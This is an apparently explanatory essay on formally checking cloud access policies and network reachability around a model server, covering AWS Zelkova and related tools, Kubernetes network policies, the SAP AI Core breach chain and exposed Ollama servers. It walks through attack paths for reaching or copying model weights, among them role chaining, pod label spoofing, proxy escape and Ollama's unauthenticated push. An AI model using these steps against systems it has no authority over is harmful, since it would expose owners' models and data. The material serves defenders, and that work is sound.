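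### What counts as public?

Most customers never write a rule like *B*, so AWS also offers ready-made checks. The best known is for S3, AWS's file-storage service. It is called S3 Block Public Access, and it stops customers from accidentally opening a storage bucket to the world. It needs a definition of "public" that works without customer input.

AWS's *Understanding S3 Block Public Access* explains that the check infers from the policy whom the customer trusts, then looks for access by anyone else. An account number or an organisation's identifier can establish trust, because someone owns and controls it. A policy that admits a whole organisation therefore isn't public, even if the organisation has hundreds of thousands of users.

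A policy with many restrictions can still be public. In one of AWS's examples, the caller must be named Alice, have a tag for the finance department, belong to some organisation, use two-factor authentication and an encrypted connection, and come from a particular private network address. A stranger can meet all these conditions from their own account by creating a user named Alice, tagging her and setting up a private network with the right address.

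The tool proves a property that Bouchet, Cook and colleagues (2020) call Trust Safety in *Block Public Access*. To make the check fast enough, they first remove access by trusted principals. The rest is usually simple enough to check without a solver.

Block Public Access would not help Acme find its missing slash, because both versions of the policy are public and S3 rejects both while the setting is on. It has been on by default for new buckets since April 2023. To publish anything from `acme-models`, Acme would have to turn the setting off for the bucket that also holds its private weights, so it would do better to put the public models in a separate bucket. That bucket may also need a separate account, because AWS applies the most restrictive combination of the bucket and account settings.

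### Counting network addresses

Network addresses don't fit this definition of trust well. A company may own millions of them, so a policy can sensibly list a large range. But a policy that lists hundreds of such ranges could cover the entire internet.

AWS's answer was to set a limit. According to D’Antoni, Gacek and colleagues (2024), in *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies*, a policy is public if it admits untrusted callers from more than 2²⁴ addresses, or 16,777,216. That is the size of a block in which every address starts with the same number, such as 19.0.0.0 to 19.255.255.255. ("Model" in the paper's title has its meaning from logic, a solution to a formula.)

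Solvers are good at finding one solution and bad at counting them, so D'Antoni and colleagues group together addresses that the policy treats alike. In their example, Alice may connect from addresses that start with 14 or 15, and Bob from addresses that start with 20 or 21. A Deny blocks everything that starts with 14. The names don't establish trust, so the outcome depends on the addresses:

| Addresses starting with | Number of addresses | Allowed? |
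|---|---|---|
| 14 | 16,777,216 | no |
| 15 | 16,777,216 | yes |
| 20 or 21 | 33,554,432 | yes |

The solver tests one address from each group and adds up the sizes of the groups that pass. The total is 50,331,648, three times the limit, so the policy is public.

One of Zelkova's solvers can't combine arithmetic with reasoning about strings. A second version of the method therefore works out beforehand which combinations of groups would exceed the limit, so the solver only has to check whether the policy allows one of them. D'Antoni and colleagues tried both versions on 700,000 policies, allowing three seconds for each. The version with arithmetic timed out on 13 policies and the other on 7.

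### A list of who has access

IAM Access Analyzer, which AWS launched in December 2019, also doesn't require customers to write a specification. (IAM, for Identity and Access Management, is AWS's permission system.) It uses a method called stratified abstraction to produce a short list of who has access, and the customer decides whether each entry is intended.

Suppose a policy on Acme's bucket has three statements. One allows requests from the serving network or the research network, another allows requests from a partner organisation, and the last denies requests from the research network unless they come from Acme's own organisation. The algorithm starts with the broadest possible entry, "anyone, from anywhere", and makes entries narrower only where it has to:

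1. Every request that the policy allows involves one of the two networks or one of the two organisations. "Anyone, from anywhere" is therefore too broad, and the algorithm splits it into four narrower entries.
2. It keeps "anyone on the serving network", because the policy admits people there from any organisation. It also keeps "the partner, from anywhere".
3. It rejects "anyone on the research network" and "Acme, from anywhere", because narrower entries cover everything the policy allows in each case.
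4. The only combination still uncovered is "Acme, on the research network", and the algorithm keeps it.

The customer sees three entries. Checking every combination of network and organisation would have meant nine questions and produced five entries.

The list never omits access that the policy grants, but it can include some that the policy denies. For example, the entry "The partner, from anywhere" includes access from the research network, which the last statement blocks. AWS accepted this because a precise entry would need an exception, and exceptions make the list harder to read. When AWS's researchers tested the algorithm on 165 of the more complicated policies in use, it took less than half a second per entry for all but one policy.

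Access Analyzer treats the customer's account as a zone of trust and reports access from outside it. For Acme's new folder, it would probably report that everyone can read from the bucket. That would be true before and after the administrator adds the slash, so Acme would still need its own rule *B* to find the mistake. The research notebook is inside the account, so Access Analyzer wouldn't report its access as external.

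*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) presents another way to produce readable summaries. It converts the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that accepts exactly the requests the policy allows, and uses language models to help describe those requests.

### Several policies at once

Zelkova's formula describes one policy, but AWS often consults several before deciding on a request. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) shows why it doesn't work to analyse each policy separately and combine the answers.

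The paper's example involves two accounts, and it also applies to Acme. Suppose an outside testing firm has a role called `tester` in its own account and wants to read a file in `acme-models`. Because the request involves two accounts, both must allow it.

| Acme's bucket policy allows | The firm's policy on `tester` allows the read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the firm's account | no | denied |
| nobody | yes | denied |
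| the firm's account | yes | allowed |

In the last row, Acme has given access to the firm's account, and the firm has passed that access on to `tester`. But Acme's policy doesn't mention `tester`, so if Zelkova analyses that policy alone, it finds no allowed request from `tester`. It finds the same for the second row, where Acme's policy allows nobody. The firm's policy allows the read in both rows, so the two rows produce the same pair of answers, and no way of combining them can get both results right.

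Barnett and colleagues' tool, IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer, evaluates the bucket policy twice, once with `tester` as the principal and once with the firm's account. If no Deny applies, the rule for this case is:

```
allowed = (role's policy allows the role)
          ∧ (bucket policy allows the role ∨ bucket policy allows its account)
```

In a test on about 1,500 combinations of policies and requests, the tool agreed with AWS's real authorisation code every time. A third program, which followed AWS's public documentation, got two unusual cases wrong, and AWS corrected the documentation. The test covered how policies combine and relied on Zelkova's earlier record for the meaning of each policy.

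Zelkova answers 99% of requests within 349 milliseconds and handles about two million a week. When the paper appeared, the tool was available only inside Amazon, where one security team used it to list every principal that could reach sensitive customer data.

### Cedar

Identity policies control access to AWS resources. A company can control actions inside its own application with Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS. For example, Acme's gateway could use Cedar rules to let customers request predictions but allow only operations staff to load models.

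In 2025, AWS released free tools for checking Cedar policies. *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a compiler that turns the policies into formulas for a solver. AWS wrote the compiler in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs, and proved that it translates policies correctly. This proof is a stronger guarantee than the years of testing and use that support Zelkova's translation.

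In one of AWS's examples, a photo-sharing application has a single rule that lets people view photos they own and any photo that isn't private. A developer splits it into three simpler rules: owners may view their photos, anyone may view image files, and nobody may view private files. The comparison tool reports that the new rules are less permissive, because the third one stops owners from viewing their own private photos. Applying the privacy exception only to the second rule makes the two versions equivalent.

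### Is a proof necessary?

*Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, a talk at the cloud-security conference fwd:cloudsec in July 2022, argued that Zelkova's formal guarantees are "likely unnecessary for the problem space". The speaker had built a simplified version of Zelkova and found it hard to express broad requirements as comparisons between policies. The abstract also warns that verification is only as strong as its specification, but still encourages organisations to adopt such tools.

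AWS's results partly support the objection. Bouchet and colleagues usually didn't need a solver to decide whether a policy was public, and about 72% of the policies in D'Antoni and colleagues' test were trivial to decide. An experienced administrator could probably judge many of those policies by eye.

The remaining policies are the problem, because nobody can reliably identify them beforehand. Acme's faulty policy had one short statement and would have looked trivial. Skipping a check also saves little time, since each one takes a fraction of a second. The shortcut that Bouchet and colleagues use is safe only because they first defined exactly what it had to preserve.

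At the same conference, Jones and Gupta presented a more formal approach, which applies SMT solvers to a whole account's permissions. Datadog Security Labs reported that Jones and Gupta's open-source tool, IAMSpy, builds on ideas from Zelkova. Three years later, the abstract of *Trust Issues* (fwd:cloudsec, 2025) still described the question "Who can access this S3 bucket?" as surprisingly hard to answer. Its solution was to simulate the combined effect of all the policies.

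The warning about specifications is harder to answer. If Acme's administrator had also left out the slash in *B*, *P* would have implied *B*, and Zelkova would have proved the faulty policy correct. Access Analyzer reduces this risk because it starts from the policy and needs no *B*, but someone still has to read the list and recognise an entry that shouldn't be there.

### Access through other roles and resources

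Even a correct proof about a bucket's policy covers only requests to that bucket. It doesn't cover the copies of the weights on the model server's disk and Acme's NFS share. It also doesn't account for permissions granted by an identity's own policies, including those on SageMaker's default role.

Zelkova's check can also miss access gained through a chain of roles. Suppose a Deny statement prevents a user from reading a bucket, but the user may create roles and attach policies to them. The user can create a role with full access, assume it and read the bucket, even though Zelkova would be right that the user's own identity can't read it.

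Amazon addresses this problem with a tool called Security Invariants, which Xu, Guo and colleagues described in *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning* (2024). It builds a graph whose nodes include roles, buckets and other cloud resources. Where a policy determines whether one resource can reach another, the tool uses Zelkova to check for access and draws the edge accordingly. A second program then searches the graph for patterns that break Amazon's security rules.

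In one example, role R1 can take on R2, R2 can take on R3, and R3 can attach policies to R1. Whoever holds R1 can therefore move through R2 to R3 and give R1 an administrator's permissions. Checking each role separately would miss this risk, because it comes from the loop between them.

Amazon runs the tool on its own services before launch, and the tool can analyse more than 600 million resources in 24 hours. The teams responsible for those services marked 7.0% of its findings as not useful. Most of these findings described real settings that another control had already made safe, and the tool was wrong in only 0.1% of all findings. Xu and colleagues report these false alarms but not the number of dangerous paths the tool missed, and missed paths matter more to a company that relies on it to protect model weights.

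Acme's two-step path would be hard for Zelkova to handle. Zelkova can establish what `notebook-role` may write and what `serving-role` may read, but the link between the two roles depends on a Triton setting that no AWS policy records. Someone would have to add that link to the graph by hand, like the `loadsCodeFrom` fact in MulVAL.

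## Kubernetes network policies around an inference service

AWS's identity policies control who may read a file in a bucket, but network rules control who may open a connection to port 8000 on a model server. Many companies now run their servers on Kubernetes, which has its own network rules. Kubernetes is open-source software that starts containers on a group of machines and replaces containers that fail. *Enabling Network Policy Enforcement in Service Meshes* (Farkiani, Liu and Crowley, 2025) puts its market share at 83%. Kubernetes may put Acme's model server and a researcher's notebook on the same machine, and a security group usually can't give them different rules because it applies to the whole machine.

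A Kubernetes cluster runs programs in pods on machines called nodes. A pod is one or more containers that Kubernetes manages as a unit. According to Kubernetes' *Services, Load Balancing, and Networking*, each pod has its own address in the cluster, and its containers share one local network. If a program listens only on 127.0.0.1, the other containers in its pod can therefore reach it, but other pods cannot. Each pod belongs to a namespace, a named group that often corresponds to a team. Whoever deploys a pod also chooses its labels, which are short key-value pairs such as `app: gateway`.

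### What a network policy means

By default, any pod can connect to any other pod and to the internet. A network policy changes that for the pods it selects. It has a selector, which picks pods by their labels, a direction (incoming, outgoing or both), and a list of permitted peers and ports. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* gives the exact meaning. Once any policy selects a pod for incoming traffic, the only connections that can reach the pod are those that some policy lists. Outgoing traffic works the same way but separately, and a connection needs permission at both ends:

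```
connect(s, d, port) = out(s, d, port) ∧ in(s, d, port)

in(s, d, port) = (no policy selects d for incoming traffic)
                 ∨ (some policy that selects d lists s and port)
```

Here *s* is the source pod and *d* is the destination, and `out` has the same form as `in` with the roles swapped. There are two exceptions: a pod can't block connections from itself, and no policy can block traffic between a pod and the node it runs on.

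The first policy to select a pod restricts access, and later policies can only allow more. If a developer who is debugging a problem adds a policy that admits everyone, no other policy can override it, so somebody has to find and delete it. AWS's security groups work the same way. Kubernetes' *KEP-2091*, a design proposal, explains that network policies were intended for developers, who can prevent a connection by not allowing it. This design doesn't suit an administrator who needs a rule that developers can't undo.

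ClusterNetworkPolicy, a newer kind of rule, has an explicit Deny. Kubernetes' *API update for v1alpha2* (2025) gives an example that blocks all traffic from the cluster's pods to one sensitive namespace. Seetharaman's *Network Policy API v0.2.0 released* (2026) announced the first release to include ClusterNetworkPolicy, named two network plugins that already supported it, and set a beta version as the next goal. Google added it to its Kubernetes service as a preview in August 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Google adds cluster-wide network policy to GKE preview*). Most clusters will probably depend on the older rules for some time.

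Kubernetes stores network policies but relies on a separate network plugin to enforce them. If the plugin doesn't support them, an administrator can still create a policy, but it has no effect. Farkiani and colleagues note that some plugins ignore policies, and they cite earlier work in which only 9% of clusters had any network policies. A pod that starts before the plugin has processed a new policy may run unprotected for a while, and the Kubernetes API offers no way to find out when the plugin has finished. The plugin also determines whether a new policy cuts connections that are already open.

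### Four pods at Acme

Suppose Acme moves its programs to a cluster with two namespaces. The `models` namespace holds the model server and the release job. The `apps` namespace holds the customer gateway and the research notebook, because both have web pages. Each pod has an `app` label with its own name. At first Acme has no policies, so each pod can connect to the other three on any port.

An administrator then creates a policy in `models`. It applies to incoming traffic to pods labelled `app: model-server` and allows connections from the gateway to port 8000. The table shows which connections the network now permits.

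| From ↓ / To → | Gateway | Model server | Notebook | Release job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | – | port 8000 | any port | any port |
| Model server | any port | – | any port | any port |
| Notebook | any port | none | – | any port |
| Release job | any port | none | any port | – |

Only the model server's column has changed. The notebook can't connect to the server, but it can still connect to the gateway and request a prediction like any customer with a key. The table covers only single connections. Finding longer routes also requires tracking who controls which pod, as MulVAL does. An intruder who takes over the gateway can reach everything in the gateway's row, including port 8000.

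The model server's row hasn't changed, because the policy covers only incoming traffic. The two-step path from the first section is therefore still open, and a researcher's code running inside the server can send the weights out. Acme could add a second policy that isolates the server for outgoing traffic and allows only file storage and name lookups. All three cells in the row would then read "none". Blocking all outgoing traffic would also block the lookups, and the server could no longer find the bucket by name.

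Even this leaves some ways to send data out. Kubernetes always permits replies on an allowed connection, so the code could hide weights in its answers to the gateway. The storage rule also can't restrict the server to Acme's buckets, because it works by network address and a cloud provider's storage service uses the same addresses for many customers' buckets.

Labels are also a weak point. The policy admits any pod in `apps` with the label `app: gateway` and doesn't otherwise check that the pod is the gateway. Anyone who can label pods in `apps` in Acme's cluster, such as a researcher with permission to start pods there, could in effect reach the model by giving a pod that label and connecting to port 8000.

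### One hyphen

The administrator's rule has to identify the gateway by both its namespace and its label. In YAML, the format of Kubernetes configuration files, the correct version is:

```
- from:
  - namespaceSelector:
      matchLabels:
        kubernetes.io/metadata.name: apps
    podSelector:
      matchLabels:
        app: gateway
```

The next version has one more hyphen, in front of `podSelector`:

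```
- from:
  - namespaceSelector:
      matchLabels:
        kubernetes.io/metadata.name: apps
  - podSelector:
      matchLabels:
        app: gateway
```

Each hyphen starts a new list item. The first version has one item with two conditions, and a pod must meet both. The second has two items, and a pod needs to match only one. Its first item admits every pod in `apps`, and its second admits pods labelled `app: gateway` in the policy's own namespace, `models`, which has no such pods.

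| Pod | Namespace | Label | Admitted if both must match | Admitted if either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | `apps` | `app: gateway` | yes | yes |
| Notebook | `apps` | `app: notebook` | no | yes |
| Release job | `models` | `app: release-job` | no | no |

Under the second version, the notebook can reach port 8000 without going through the gateway. A researcher therefore does not need a customer's key. The researcher could also send management requests, such as one to unload a model that customers are using.

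Testing the gateway wouldn't reveal the mistake, since customers get their predictions either way. Checking the file's format wouldn't either, because both versions of Acme's rule fit the official Kubernetes schema. *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild* (2026), which draws on 2,662 problems that developers described on Stack Overflow, uses language models to correct faulty configurations and then checks the results against the same schema. The Kubernetes documentation suggests viewing the cluster's interpretation of the policy, which would reveal the mistake, but only if the administrator thinks to do it.

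An implication check like Zelkova's would find it. Written as formulas over the calling pod, the intended rule *A* and the faulty rule *B* are:

```
A:  namespace = apps ∧ app = gateway
B:  namespace = apps ∨ (namespace = models ∧ app = gateway)
```

A solver that looks for a pod that *B* admits and *A* doesn't could return `namespace = apps, app = notebook`.

### Misconfigurations in 287 applications

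Administrators often install Kubernetes applications from Helm charts, which are packages of configuration templates that someone else maintains, and get whatever network rules come with them. In *Inside Job*, Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2025) examined the Helm charts of 287 open-source applications from six organisations, including Bitnami, Wikimedia and the European Environment Agency. They assumed that an intruder already controls one container, with ordinary access to the cluster's network and no other privileges. Someone using Acme's notebook has the same access.

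The researchers compared each application's configuration with its behaviour. A program first read the configuration files and recorded the ports, labels and services they declared. (A Kubernetes service is a fixed name and address that forwards requests to whichever pods have certain labels.) The researchers then installed the application in an empty cluster and listed the open ports. They did this twice to identify ports that the operating system assigns at random, since those numbers change between runs. They rebuilt the cluster before each new application, and at the end they compared labels across all 287 applications.

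They found 634 misconfigurations, and 259 of the applications had at least one.

| Misconfiguration | Number |
|---|---|
| No active network policy | 241 |
| Open port that the configuration doesn't declare | 188 |
| Declared port on which nothing listens | 67 |
| Same labels on unrelated resources | 57 |
| Port number that changes at every start | 35 |
| Service with an incorrect port reference | 35 |
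| Container on the host network | 11 |

The 188 undeclared ports are possible because Kubernetes treats a port declaration as documentation, so leaving a port out doesn't close it. Bitnami's chart for Apache Flink, a data-processing system, listed ports 6121, 6123 and 8081. The running program didn't use 6121, and it had opened an undeclared port, 43271, which the operating system had picked. An administrator who wrote a policy from the declared list would have wrong information. Model servers can have the same problem. For example, the PyTorch listener covered by vLLM's warning is easy to leave out of a declaration.

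Two of the cases show what an intruder could gain. Concourse, a program for building and testing software, sends commands to its worker machines through ports that only its own pod should be able to use. But any pod in the cluster could connect to these ports, and the researchers used them to run their own containers and edit running jobs. Two components of Thanos, a monitoring system, had the same label. An intruder inside one could receive requests meant for the other, because the service forwards requests to every pod with that label. If Acme's notebook and model server shared a label, Kubernetes could send some of the customers' prompts to the notebook.

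Eleven existing security scanners missed most of these problems. Ten flagged containers on the host network, but only four reported missing network policies. Only Kubescape reported shared labels, and none found an undeclared port. Six of the scanners read only configuration files, so they couldn't detect which ports a running program opens. The other five could have checked, but they read the configuration from the Kubernetes API and didn't inspect the ports inside the containers. Bufalino and colleagues also found that most of the scanners never compared one kind of resource with another, such as a service with the pods behind it.

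Enabling network policies did not always block access to misconfigured ports. Of the 287 applications, 101 came with policies, many of them inactive by default. After the researchers activated them all, misconfigured ports in 18 applications were still reachable from elsewhere in the cluster, on 67 pods and through three services. The paper describes the policies as failing in most cases, which is too strong for Bitnami, where the problem remained in three of 48 applications. At the European Environment Agency, however, all eight applications with any misconfiguration still had reachable ports.

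Some of those policies were too loose. Random port numbers caused other failures, because a policy writer who doesn't know the number must either block the port and break the application or open a wide range of ports. Some strict policies had no effect because they applied to pods on the host network.

The figure of 241 is for charts as published, with default settings. A careful company may add its own policies after installing one, and several chart authors told the researchers that they expect this. One advised security-sensitive users to begin by allowing nothing and then add permissions based on observed traffic. Others thought policies were too specific to each user to belong in a chart. Chart authors and the companies that install charts each seem to have been relying on the other to do the work. The companies wanted accurate port lists because they generate policies from them.

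Some of the misconfigurations counted are not dangerous. Nearly half of Wikimedia's applications had undeclared ports, for example, but Wikimedia leaves internal ports undeclared on purpose, and its own tool uses the declared ports to generate policies that block every undeclared port. The researchers had no independent way to judge severity, and their test could miss a port that opens only after traffic arrives. But the developers they contacted accepted the findings as misconfigurations, rated shared labels the most serious, and had fixed thirty applications by the time the paper appeared.

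Charts that organisations wrote for themselves had far fewer misconfigurations than charts written for others. Only 39% of the Wikimedia and European Environment Agency applications had any misconfiguration. They averaged about 0.7 each in the paper's table, compared with 2.3 for the shared charts from Bitnami and Banzai Cloud. (The paper's text gives higher averages than the table.) People who write shared charts want them to work for everyone on the first try, and an open network makes that easier.

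### Containers on the host network

The smallest category in the table, with 11 cases, may matter more for model servers than for most software. A pod can be set to use its node's network directly instead of having its own address. Monitoring tools do this to read the machine's statistics, and Bufalino and colleagues mention machine-learning jobs that do it to move large amounts of data between machines faster.

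Kubernetes doesn't define how network policies affect a pod that uses its node's network (`hostNetwork: true`). A network plugin may be able to distinguish the pod's traffic from the node's other traffic and apply policies as usual. According to the Kubernetes documentation, most plugins can't, and they treat the pod as part of the node. These plugins don't match the pod by its labels, so a policy that selects it has no effect on it.

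If Acme put its model server on the host network, the administrator's policy would probably stop working without any error message, and the notebook could connect to port 8000 at the node's address. If the notebook were on the host network instead, and ran on the same node as the model server, it could connect however strict the server's policy was, because policies can't block a node's traffic to its own pods. Acme can prevent both problems by forbidding host networking in `apps` and `models`. If a training job needs the speed of host networking, it could run on nodes that host no model server.

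### SAP AI Core

SAP's customers train and run models on a service called SAP AI Core. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes what the cloud-security company's researchers could reach in 2024 from an ordinary customer account. Customers' jobs run as pods in a cluster that many tenants share. SAP restricted each job's network access with Istio, which puts a small proxy in every pod and routes the pod's traffic through it. The proxy allowed a job very little contact with SAP's internal network.

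SAP's design assumed that a customer's code couldn't get around a proxy in its own pod, and this turned out to be wrong. The services on the internal network made a further assumption, that anyone able to connect to them was entitled to. The resulting chain of access was:

1. A customer may run any code in a pod, because that is what the service is for.
2. The code could get out from behind the proxy and connect to SAP's internal network.
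3. Several services there asked for no credentials. Six file shares held customers' code and training data, sorted by customer, and callers could read and change the files. A logging service gave out the cloud keys to its stored logs. An installation tool gave out credentials for the registry that held SAP's container images.
4. The installation tool had authority over the whole cluster, so anyone who could use the tool had that authority too.
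5. Control of the cluster gave access to other customers' models and datasets, and to the keys they had stored for their own accounts at AWS, Microsoft Azure and elsewhere.

The fourth step is another instance of Hardy's confused deputy. The last step extended the damage beyond SAP, because a customer's AWS keys could open storage unrelated to the service.

Wiz reported the flaws on 25 January 2024, and SAP fixed the first one and replaced the exposed secrets on 16 February. Twelve days later the researchers bypassed the fix using two new flaws. SAP had fixed everything by 15 May, a date SecurityWeek also gives for the patches. According to Wiz, no customer data was compromised. Wiz argues that the escape from the proxy would have been a minor incident if the internal services had required credentials.

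An Istio proxy can protect a model server from its callers, but it can't reliably confine a hostile job in its own pod. Istio's *Security Best Practices* describes a "minimal security boundary" between an application and the proxy beside it, because the two share a pod and the application may be able to remove or replace the proxy. Istio does guarantee that a client can't bypass the proxy in another pod. Istio's *Security Model* likewise guarantees that incoming traffic passes through the proxy, but not that outgoing traffic does.

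Istio recommends adding a Kubernetes network policy for outgoing traffic. The network plugin normally enforces the policy from outside the pod, where a customer's code has no control. A policy that blocked customers' pods from reaching the internal services would probably have stopped the attack chain against SAP at the second step, if the plugin supported policies and customers couldn't choose the host network.

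Where the network plugin doesn't support network policies, a design by Farkiani and colleagues could be used instead. It sends traffic through separate proxy pods, and each receiving pod drops packets that lack the right key. In a prototype with three small services and one outside user, the design added less than a millisecond to each request. The prototype still lacked the central component for handing out keys.

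### Checkers for whole cloud networks

A table for four pods has only 12 cells to check, but one for a large network has far more, and each cell can depend on route tables, firewalls and load balancers as well as on the rules at either end. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks*, by Backes, Bayless and colleagues, describes Tiros, which Amazon built to check what can reach what by analysing the network's configuration, without sending any packets.

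Tiros combines a specification of how each AWS network component behaves, a snapshot of one customer's network, and a question. It can encode the result in Datalog, the language of MulVAL's rules, with more than 240 rules for AWS's components. It can also give an SMT solver a graph of the network and a packet whose contents are unknown. The packet's protocol, two addresses and two port numbers take up 104 bits, which allows about 2 × 10³¹ different packets.

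Each edge in the graph carries conditions on the packet. In Acme's original set-up, without Kubernetes, the edge into the model server requires the packet's destination to be the server's address. The security group also requires the source to be in the gateway's group and the port to be 8000. The solver looks for a packet and a connected path that satisfy every condition at once. If none exists, no packet can get from the source to the destination.

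Backes, Bayless and colleagues compared the two methods on 10,000 customer networks from December 2018. The SMT solver took a median of 1.39 seconds, and the Datalog solver 5.1 seconds. On artificial networks of 100,000 machines, the SMT solver usually finished and the Datalog solver never did. But the SMT solver took almost an hour on one artificial network of 10,000 machines, because it had to list a huge number of paths one at a time. The Datalog solver finished that network in 81 seconds.

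A later version also explains why a connection fails. Bayless, Backes and colleagues, in *Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths*, look for a minimal correction subset. If *F* is the full set of conditions and no packet satisfies them all, this is a subset *C* such that:

- some packet satisfies everything in *F* except *C*
- putting any single condition from *C* back makes the journey impossible again.

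In one example, a machine can't reach the internet because its security group blocks the traffic and it has no public address. The tool reports both causes, so the user doesn't fix one only to run into the other.

AWS offers this for repairing broken connections, but Acme could use it to check how well its model server is protected. Acme would ask for a path from the internet to port 8000 and count the settings that block it. If *C* contains only the security group's inbound rule, one careless edit would expose the server. A longer list is less informative, because a minimal set isn't always the smallest one and another route might need fewer changes.

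Microsoft's SecGuru checks access lists and routing rules in Azure, though Backes, Bayless and colleagues note that it doesn't support queries about a whole network. *Analyzing public cloud and hybrid networks* shows how Batfish traces paths through networks that are partly on AWS and partly on a company's own premises. *Network Services Anomalies in NFV* (2022) describes ATPG, which works on a live network and computes the smallest set of test packets that exercises every forwarding rule. AutoNet (Sviridov, Shen and Cardoso, 2024) also changes the configuration. The user states which connections to allow or forbid, and a solver finds the smallest set of edits that achieves this.

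### What a reachability proof assumes

Bayless and colleagues say that Tiros will find a path if one exists, within the part of AWS's networking that it supports. According to AWS's *Reachability Analyzer* (2026), the guide to the product built on Tiros, the tool considers only IPv4 addresses and doesn't support firewall rules based on domain names. If Acme's server also has an IPv6 address, a result of "not reachable" therefore doesn't rule out access over IPv6.

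A second AWS product, Network Access Analyzer, searches for every path of a kind the customer wants to rule out, such as any path from the internet to a model server. Its guarantee is weaker, although its purpose seems closer to what Acme needs. According to AWS's *How Network Access Analyzer works* (2026), it returns a representative selection of paths on a best-effort basis, leaves out paths through other accounts or regions, and doesn't analyse firewall rules. It can therefore report a path that a firewall blocks, and an empty result doesn't prove that no such path exists.

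Any result also applies only to the snapshot. Sviridov and colleagues point out that companies may change a cloud network several times an hour, and that one set of rules often applies to several machines. If Acme's model server shares a security group with another machine, opening a port for that machine also opens it on the model server. Acme would have to repeat the analysis after every change.

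Tiros's proof concerns packets, so it has much the same limitation with Acme's gateway as MulVAL does. A customer's packets stop at the gateway, which opens a new connection to the server. Tiros can therefore correctly prove that no packet gets from the internet to port 8000, even while thousands of customers use the model every hour.

The components that AWS lists for Reachability Analyzer include machines, load balancers and security groups, but not Kubernetes network policies. If Acme's notebook and model server are pods on the same node, the tool can't analyse the connection between them. Kubernetes doesn't provide a tool for this either, and its documentation lists reachability tools among the features that network policies don't yet offer. *Cilium and VDM* (2024) is an early step towards formally analysing the policies of Cilium, a Kubernetes network plugin.

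Finally, a path to a port doesn't mean that a program is listening there. AWS's configuration doesn't record a server's bind address, which is set on the machine. If Acme's server listened only on 127.0.0.1, an open security group would do no harm, but Tiros would still report the port as reachable. Someone could then expose the model to the internet by changing the bind address to 0.0.0.0, and Tiros's report wouldn't change.

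## Ollama servers open to the internet

A careless bind address does the most harm when nothing else protects the server, as is usually the case with Ollama, a popular free program for downloading and running language models on one's own computer. Ollama has no built-in login, so anyone who can connect to it can use it. Scans in 2025 and 2026 found many thousands of Ollama servers that accepted connections from anywhere on the internet.

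### How a local program becomes public

According to Ollama's documentation, a standard installation listens only locally, on 127.0.0.1, port 11434. To use it from another machine, an operator changes one setting, `OLLAMA_HOST`, usually to 0.0.0.0. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) and Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) both describe Ollama as public by default, as people often do, but this is wrong for a standard installation.

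The claim is closer to the truth for Ollama's container image. Wiz's *Probllama* reports that the server inside the image listens on 0.0.0.0 and runs as root. Listening on 0.0.0.0 doesn't expose the server by itself, because the container has its own private network. If the server listened only on 127.0.0.1 inside the container, even the host machine couldn't use it. Exposure depends on how the operator connects the container's port to the host's port. The command in Ollama's container instructions uses the option `-p 11434:11434`, which gives no address. Docker, whose software runs the container, warns that a port published this way is open to the outside world as well as to the host. Writing `-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434` would keep it local to the host.

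Ollama's announcement of the image (2023) already included the same option. Someone who follows the official instructions exactly therefore gets a server that accepts connections from the whole network, even without changing `OLLAMA_HOST`.

Whether strangers can then connect depends on the firewalls in between. A home router usually blocks them, while a rented cloud machine with a public address may not. A firewall on the machine itself may protect it less than its owner expects. Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) point out in *InferD*, a paper about decoy AI servers, that container software edits the machine's firewall rules directly, and higher-level firewall settings don't intercept traffic the container software has already let through.

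A server that listens only on 127.0.0.1 can also be reachable from the internet. Ollama's documentation shows how to place the web server Nginx in front of Ollama, and how to use ngrok or Cloudflare Tunnel, two services that give a local program a public address. A stranger connects to Nginx or the tunnel, which connects to Ollama from the same machine. The sample Nginx configuration forwards every request without requiring a password.

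| Set-up | Where Ollama listens | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard installation | 127.0.0.1 | programs on the same machine |
| `OLLAMA_HOST` set to 0.0.0.0 | every interface | anyone the firewalls admit |
| Container, official command | every interface of the container, published on every interface of the machine | anyone the firewalls admit |
| Container, published on 127.0.0.1 | every interface of the container | programs on the same machine |
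| Sample Nginx configuration | 127.0.0.1 | anyone who can reach Nginx |

A server can also listen on 0.0.0.0 and be safe. Google Cloud's *Run LLM inference on GPUs with Gemma 4 and Ollama* uses the same container image with `OLLAMA_HOST` set to 0.0.0.0, but its deployment command configures Google's platform to refuse unauthenticated callers, which makes up for Ollama's lack of a login.

### Should Ollama have a login?

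Users have asked for one since October 2023. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* traces the requests, which included working code that the maintainers turned down. Ollama's founder argued that people need many different kinds of authentication, and that proxy servers such as Nginx already provide them. (Ray, another system for serving models, also leaves this protection to the network around it.)

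LeakIX, which scans the internet for exposed services, replies that in practice nobody adds the proxy. Its scan can't establish that, because it doesn't count servers whose operators added a login. But its comparison with Redis, an older database program, is persuasive. Redis once accepted connections on all interfaces without a password, and intruders compromised thousands of servers. Since 2016, it has refused outside connections unless the operator explicitly allows them. With the same default, Ollama would still let operators open the port, but they would also have to decide who may use it.

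A key for Ollama would be of little use unless it covered every operation, which vLLM's key does not. The Ollama operations that most need protection are unrelated to predictions.

### Predictions and management on one port

Unlike TorchServe, Ollama takes predictions and management requests on the same port, so a firewall can't allow one and block the other. Anyone who can request a completion can also list the stored models, delete them, download new ones, or create a model with their own system prompt (standing instructions that shape every answer). In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, insecurestack tested deletion on their own server, and Ollama removed the model without requiring credentials.

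The management API also includes an operation called push, which uploads a stored model to a registry on another machine. A caller at the endpoint can therefore get the files as well:

1. A stranger may connect to port 11434, because the bind address and the firewalls allow it.
2. Ollama accepts a push request from any caller.
3. Ollama's own account can read the model files, so Ollama can upload them.
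4. The stranger reads the copy at the other end.

File permissions on the weights make no difference here, because Ollama acts as a confused deputy.

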